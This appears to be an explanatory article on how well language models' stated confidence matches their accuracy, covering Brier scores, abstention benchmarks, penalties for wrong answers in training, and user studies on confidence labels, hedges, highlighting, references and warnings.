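Suppose an answer has a true probability q of being right, and the model states p. The expected score is

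q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The stated probability affects only the first part on the right-hand side, which is smallest when p equals q. If the true probability is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 90% gives 0.25 and stating 100% gives 0.30. The squaring is essential because it removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the penalty were simply the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, it would average 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%.

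GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351. Stating 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, and stating 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.09, although neither would have helped anyone choose between problems.

The q(1 − q) term depends on how predictable the outcomes are, so the Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone. A model can score better than another just by getting more questions right with high confidence.

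### How well recent models do

Calibration varies greatly with the questions asked. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions they had written, including physical puzzles, calculations and questions about the exact wording of books. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103 (lower is better). Five models did worse than random guessing, which scores 0.1875, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

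The two best models did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Scale AI publishes results for the exam and computes calibration error from the confidence each model states. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces Scale AI's figures from February 2026. The table compares these with ECEs from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), and the study of open conjectures.

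| Questions | Model | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Proof tasks | GPT-5.2 | 0.12 |
| Proof tasks | Gemini 3.1 | 0.12 |
| Proof tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.13 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Scale AI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.46 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Scale AI) | GPT-5 Pro | 0.49 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Scale AI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.50 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Wang and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.50 |
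| Humanity's Last Exam (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5 mini | 0.58 |
| Open conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 0.51 |

Scale AI squares the gaps before averaging them, so its figures give more weight to large gaps than the ECEs do. Some of the error may also come from the exam itself. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Even so, with errors this large, a high confidence percentage on a very hard question is little reason to believe the answer.

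An average can also hide a range where the scores are reliable. On the proof tasks, GPT-5.2's error was 0.008 when it gave its highest confidence ratings, but 0.5 in its worst bin of ratings.

For the newest models, there are better figures on abstention than on stated percentages. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise refusals. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right answers and a net score of 67 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong). It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to 4% of the questions it didn't get right.

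A user who asks a question the model can't answer correctly is therefore much more likely to get a false answer from Fable 5.2 than from Argon. But Fable 5.2 also answers more questions correctly than any other model on the benchmark. A low rate of false answers isn't impressive by itself, because a model can achieve it by refusing almost everything. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%.

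Anthropic reports that its newer Mythos 5.1 model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

Companies' own figures can be hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then changed it to 2% about three hours later. OpenAI also lowered the previous model's figure from 12.2% to 9.4%, and said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate. The choice of denominator can matter even more. Fable 5.2's wrong answers make up 12% of all AA-Omniscience questions but about 57% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

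### Why models guess

Some errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, prove under simplifying assumptions that a model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% wrong.

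Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but the usual tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

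Training often uses the same incentives. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) points out that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers commonly gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Human raters can add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. OpenAI's 2023 data gave an early sign that such training can worsen calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

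### Does penalising wrong answers help?

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability q of being right then has an expected score of

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

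Simply telling existing models about the penalty has little effect. Wang and colleagues tested ten models with penalties of up to 100 points. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only when it is at least 99% sure, yet the models almost never abstained, even on Humanity's Last Exam. Mohamadi and colleagues got similar results with 11 models, which typically abstained less than 1% of the time but got more than 10% of answers wrong.

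A direct instruction may work better than a penalty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to ask for help whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, so the models didn't have to derive the threshold from a penalty. The instruction's effect still depended on its wording. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B hardly ever abstained at most thresholds, so the researchers generated 20 rewordings to find one that worked.

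Wang and colleagues also enforced the rule themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, went from −0.52 to −0.17 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score for refusing every question. Stated confidence helped filter out wrong answers, but it was too high, so the remaining answers were still wrong too often to be worth the penalty.

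These experiments don't refute the proposal, because it aims to change what developers train models to do. Mohamadi and colleagues tested such training on copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, using different penalties for wrong answers to hard maths problems.

| Penalty in training | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy when the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
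| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 93% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

The small penalty removed almost half of the wrong answers and lowered the share of right answers by one percentage point. The large one removed three quarters of the wrong answers, but also more than a quarter of the right ones. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made an even smaller model refuse every puzzle.

People have different stakes, so a chatbot would need to adapt to each user's accuracy target without retraining. He and colleagues argue that earlier attempts failed because a common training method rescales the rewards within each group of answers, which mostly removes the difference between mild and severe penalties. Without that rescaling, a small model learned to follow targets in the prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined to answer rose from about 19% to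 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

The results also depended on the subject. On a set of competition maths problems, a larger model met every accuracy target that He and colleagues tested. On obscure facts, its accuracy was on average 37 percentage points below the target, about the same shortfall as with ordinary training or RLCR. It refused more of these questions than the model with ordinary training, but the answers it did give were hardly more reliable. The remedy therefore worked worst on the sort of mistake that Kalai and colleagues use to introduce the problem, getting a birthday wrong.

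The choice of penalty for wrong answers can also change which model looks best on a benchmark. AA-Omniscience's penalty of 1 suits a user who wants an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2's answers would have scored about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, although a model that took the higher penalty into account would refuse more often. A penalty of 1 may be reasonable for someone asking about a film, but even 9 may be too low for someone asking whether two medicines are safe together.

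### From test questions to a personal question

Good calibration sometimes carries over between similar tests. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on one set of medical exam questions and found that its learned caution extended to another set not used in training. But an exam question is supposed to contain everything needed to answer it, while a person who asks a chatbot about a headache may not mention a new medicine because they don't know it matters.

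A chatbot company also rarely finds out what happened after it gave an answer, such as whether a headache went away or the tax office accepted a deduction. A company that values houses, by contrast, can compare its estimates with later sale prices. Without outcomes, the chatbot company can't calculate an ECE or a Brier score for these questions. Complaints would give a distorted picture, since users only report the mistakes they notice. No published study seems to have followed up people's own questions to check whether a chatbot's stated confidence was calibrated for them.

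The closest evidence comes from general questions whose answers depend on the user. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. When rules differed between the four UK nations, several chatbots presented rules from one part of the country as if they applied everywhere.

Suppose a chatbot gives the English rule with 95% confidence, and the answer is right for 95% of users in England but for nobody elsewhere. If 80 of every 100 people who ask live in England, the answer is right for 76 of them. A developer who managed to collect the outcomes could recalibrate the score to 76%. That would be correct on average, but too low for users in England and far too high for a user in Scotland. This is the grouping loss that Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe, and testing on more questions of the same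 kind wouldn't remove it.

Kalai and colleagues judge an answer only by the text of the question, so their theory leaves out such errors. In their example, a user who means landlines asks about phones and gets an answer about mobile phones. In cases like these, asking the user for the missing fact would be more useful than giving any percentage. But benchmarks that grade answers only as right or wrong give no credit for asking for clarification.

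## Chatbot users: how people read expressed confidence

One of the least common ways people check a chatbot's answer is to ask it how sure it is, according to *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from Meta and the University of Copenhagen, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Respondents more often searched online, read the sources the chatbot gave or looked at what others had said on the topic. Yet most thought it was important to know when a chatbot isn't confident, including 79% for medical advice, 77% for legal matters and 72% for financial decisions. A company that wants its users to have this information will therefore have to show it unprompted.

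### Labels, percentages and sources

Warren and colleagues tested several displays on 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. One group saw the answer alone, and the others saw it with one of five additions.

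| Addition to the answer | High-confidence version | Low-confidence version |
|---|---|---|
| Label below the answer | High confidence | Low confidence |
| More prominent chat bubble | High confidence | Low confidence |
| Percentage | 85% | 30% |
| Source icons | None | None |
| Source icons and wording | "Plant experts agree" | "Not many sources list these same instructions" |

People rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, averaging 3.77 with a high-confidence indicator and 3.62 with a low-confidence one. If ratings are normally distributed, a random person from the high-confidence group would rate the answer higher than a random person from the low-confidence group only about 55% of the time. The effect didn't differ significantly between formats, so there is no sign that changing the indicator from 30% to 85% raised ratings more than changing it from "low" to "high". Even people who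 saw a low-confidence indicator thought, on average, that the answer was more accurate than not.

The effect also didn't depend significantly on whether the answer was right. Right answers scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so correctness made as little difference as the indicator did. The researchers had attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the indicator couldn't help anyone tell them apart. Participants couldn't have known this from one conversation, but ignoring the indicator didn't put them at a disadvantage.

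Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust in the chatbot again. On the five-point scale, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Averaged over right and wrong answers, it fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. The researchers conclude that confident errors damage trust most, and recommend erring on the side of caution. High confidence had made people's first impressions more favourable, so part of the larger fall may reflect a higher starting point. The format of the indicator no longer affected trust once people knew whether the answer was right.

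All of these results are about perceptions, since participants didn't have to act on the answers by watering a plant or taking a tablet. Someone who rates a dose 3.6 out of 5 for accuracy might still call a pharmacist before taking it. Participants also saw only one answer, so they couldn't learn whether the chatbot's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, as people in the bus and frost experiments could.

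### What "85% confident" means to a reader

Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 about similar designs. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they didn't agree on what that meant. Their answers suggest at least four readings of "85% confident":

- The answer has an 85% chance of being right.
- 85% of the answer is right.
- 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites.
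- The chatbot has already checked the answer.

Several people switched between readings during the same interview. The differences matter when someone asks about a drug. On the second reading, the dose could be in the 15% of the answer that is wrong. On the last reading, the person has no reason to check any further. One interviewee explained that if a chatbot is very confident, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

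Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, although some found them vague without an explanation of where they came from. But in the experiment, people trusted the chatbot slightly less when it expressed confidence as percentages rather than labels (a difference of 0.13 standard deviations). One interviewee wanted 100% confidence for anything to do with health, a figure that a system could rarely give accurately.

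Words are also ambiguous. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people differed widely in what they counted as "very confident". A chatbot could avoid some of these problems by explaining its score in a sentence, such as "about 85 of every 100 answers like this one are right". That would rule out the last three readings, provided the score is calibrated and the company can say what "like this one" means.

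### "I'm not sure, but..."

A chatbot can also express doubt within its answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

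For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For a second group, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A third group saw no hedges, and a fourth had no AI. The table gives the researchers' estimates.

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right answers | Confidence in the AI's answers, from 1 to 5 | Willingness to rely on the AI, from 1 to 5 |
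|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" made a significant difference on all four measures, while impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear" made no significant difference on any. In a direct comparison, however, the two kinds of hedge differed significantly only in how willing people were to rely on the AI, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better on the other measures. Impersonal hedges may also improve accuracy, but by too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

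People explained the two kinds of hedge somewhat differently. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges attributed them to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often thought that the evidence conflicted or the question was hard. This might affect what people do next, because looking elsewhere seems more worthwhile if the AI's limitations are the problem than if nobody knows the answer. A few participants thought the AI was hedging to avoid liability or to seem more human.

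The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so an answer with a hedge was no more likely to be wrong than one without. The hedges could still raise people's accuracy because the AI was wrong half the time and people believed it too often. In the first-person group, a hedge raised the share of people who got a question right from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the AI was right. At those rates, random hedges stop helping once the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. Impersonal hedges lowered accuracy more when the AI was right, so they stop helping at about 57%. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a chatbot that is usually right must hedge mainly when it is wrong for its hedges to improve accuracy.

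The first-person group also did better on unhedged answers than the group that saw no hedges. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some questions may have made people more careful with all of them. The groups may also have differed by chance.

Even when the AI hedged its answers, people who saw them did no better than people without the AI. Of those without it, 93% reported searching the internet for a typical question, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers. When the AI was wrong, 33% of the people who saw unhedged answers got the question right, about half the rate among people without the AI. A more accurate AI would have been a better substitute for searching.

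### What the text of an answer conveys

Most chatbot answers come with no confidence score or hedge, so readers have to judge how reliable they are from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about reliability readers lose this way in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They computed three models' confidence from token probabilities, then showed people the models' answers with short explanations but without the scores. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right.

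The models' own scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 on multiple-choice questions and 0.78 on trivia. The readers' estimates had AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so overestimates may be smaller in everyday use. The models, which included GPT-3.5, are also old, and the gap could be larger or smaller for current ones.

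People who felt they knew a subject well were no better at spotting wrong answers about it. The text misleads readers, possibly because developers train chatbots on the preferences of human raters, who tend to like long, detailed explanations. Another possible reason is that a model which has already given an answer then produces text that supports it.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations, which began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People gave clearly higher probabilities when the phrase expressed more certainty. But they were also more confident when the explanation was long than when it was short, and least confident when they saw only the answer and the phrase. With one of the models, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34.

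The long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A chatbot that says "I'm not sure" and then writes three fluent paragraphs may therefore weaken its own warning.

The researchers also estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the cases in which a participant happened to see a suitable phrase, such as "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a calculation on existing data, and no participant used a chatbot that consistently matched its words to its confidence.

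Better estimates didn't lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice tasks, participants also had to choose an answer, and in 82% of cases they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39%. Like Ben in the earlier example, they could learn that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the internet for one.

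### One mark for the answer or several

A single score doesn't show which claim to check, so one of Warren and colleagues' interviewees suggested bolding the doubtful parts of an answer and asking the user to fact-check them. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three levels of detail. Their 192 participants, all graduates who didn't work in medicine, answered eight medical questions with a model's help. They could open links or search the web before deciding.

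One group saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty. A third saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

| What the marks applied to | Same answer as the model | Right answers | Confidence in own answer, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
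| Each claim | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the marks made people significantly more or less accurate. Shading single words made people agree with the model more often, which is the opposite of what a warning should do. Villavicencio and colleagues report that opinions of the shading were divided and that some people found it showed them where to look. The shading may also have made unshaded words seem reliable, although it was based on token probabilities, which don't show whether a word is true.

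Marks on individual claims and marks on whole answers both made people less sure of their own answers. People who saw marks on each claim also checked less. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without marks, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They seem to have cut back on searching mostly when the model was right, which makes that drop less worrying. They searched on 34% of the questions the model got wrong, the same as the overall rate without marks, and on only 16% of those it got right.

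That better targeting still didn't lead to more right answers. The questions were hard, and one participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got only half of them right. Villavicencio and colleagues also wanted to test uncertainty scores as current methods produce them, including overconfident ones, so they didn't select answers with good scores. Their experiment doesn't show what effect accurate marks on single claims could have.

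Other tests of highlighting have found conflicting effects on trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a large sample of American adults Google's AI answers to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Some people saw answers with low-confidence passages highlighted in orange, or with high-confidence passages highlighted in green as well. Highlighting made people less willing to trust the answers or share them with a friend, and Li and Aral report that this happened whether the confidence was high or low. But green never appeared without orange, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to an answer that is green throughout.

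Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Do and others that found the opposite. Highlighting text according to how likely it was to be accurate made answers easier to check and increased trust. In another experiment, by Bo and others, highlighting uncertain passages made people accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones. A third study found that programmers worked faster when a tool highlighted the code they would probably have to edit, which gave the highlighting a clear practical meaning.

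### Links that nobody opens

People in Warren and colleagues' survey relied on sources far more than on confidence scores, and the interviewees regarded sources as proof. One said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". A source has an advantage over a score because a reader can check it without knowing anything about the model.

References can reassure people who don't open them. Li and Aral gave some participants answers with references, and each of these people saw some answers with valid references and others with references that were invented, broken or otherwise invalid. References increased trust, and their validity made no difference. The increase was larger among people with less education. Readers who don't open the references can therefore learn very little from them about whether an answer is right.

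People may also overstate how much they check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants said they had used the linked sources on 64% to 72% of questions, but they clicked a link on only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the links' titles as using the sources. One participant wrote that if a link's title agreed with the AI, "then I assumed it was the right answer".

Warren and colleagues' interviewees said they might skip the sources when in a hurry, and some had come across links to websites that didn't exist. They preferred designs that showed the relevant source passage next to the claim it supported. This would save effort and make an invented source easier to notice, although a passage can still be misleading out of context. In the experiment, people shown source icons with matching wording were the most satisfied with the information they had for judging the answer. This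 doesn't show that they judged it better, since they saw only a screenshot and couldn't open anything.

### "AI can make mistakes"

Many chatbots display a general warning under every conversation. The warning requires no computation and is always true, but it is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can't help a user tell them apart. At best it makes people more careful overall, which, as with the random hedges, helps only if they were trusting the chatbot too much.

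Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning works better than the usual line at the bottom of the screen. In their study, 500 American adults each looked at five scripted health conversations with a chatbot. The comparison group saw only the usual line. The others first read a series of cards, each describing one risk, with an example of a bad answer and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Some cards described general risks of language models, and others described risks specific to health. Some people also read about the causes, such as that a model generates text from probabilities.

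Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 on a five-point scale with the usual warning and 2.73 with the cards, a fall of 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, even though both used health examples. Explaining the causes had no significant further effect.

People's confidence about deciding when to rely on a chatbot was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected the cards to increase it. Many participants wrote that they would be more careful or check important information, but few said what they would check or how. One thought that the chatbot's unreliability "seems to make it useless or require a structured way of using it".

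The flat average conceals opposite effects on confidence. Among people who saw only the usual warning, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and were surest that they could decide when to use them. The cards reduced trust and confidence among people who knew least, and increased confidence among those who knew more. Lower confidence may be an improvement for people who were overconfident, so the flat average isn't necessarily a failure. But Zhou and colleagues asked people how confident they were, not which answers they would follow, so we can't tell from the study whether anyone's decisions got better. They also measured knowledge with only two questions.

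The effect of the cards also depended on the task. They made people less inclined to choose a chatbot over an ordinary web search for medical questions and for advice on living with a condition such as arthritis. They made no noticeable difference for companionship, where people preferred the chatbot whether or not they had read about the risks. This may be because people who are lonely care less about whether a reply is accurate.

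Every group saw at least the line "AI can make mistakes", so the experiment can't show whether that line has any effect by itself. The cards also took time to read, and participants saw them only once, while being paid for their attention. Zhou and colleagues suggest attaching shorter warnings to particular requests. Each would explain why the question is difficult for a chatbot and suggest a next step, such as checking a better source or seeing a professional. They haven't yet tested whether people would follow these warnings.
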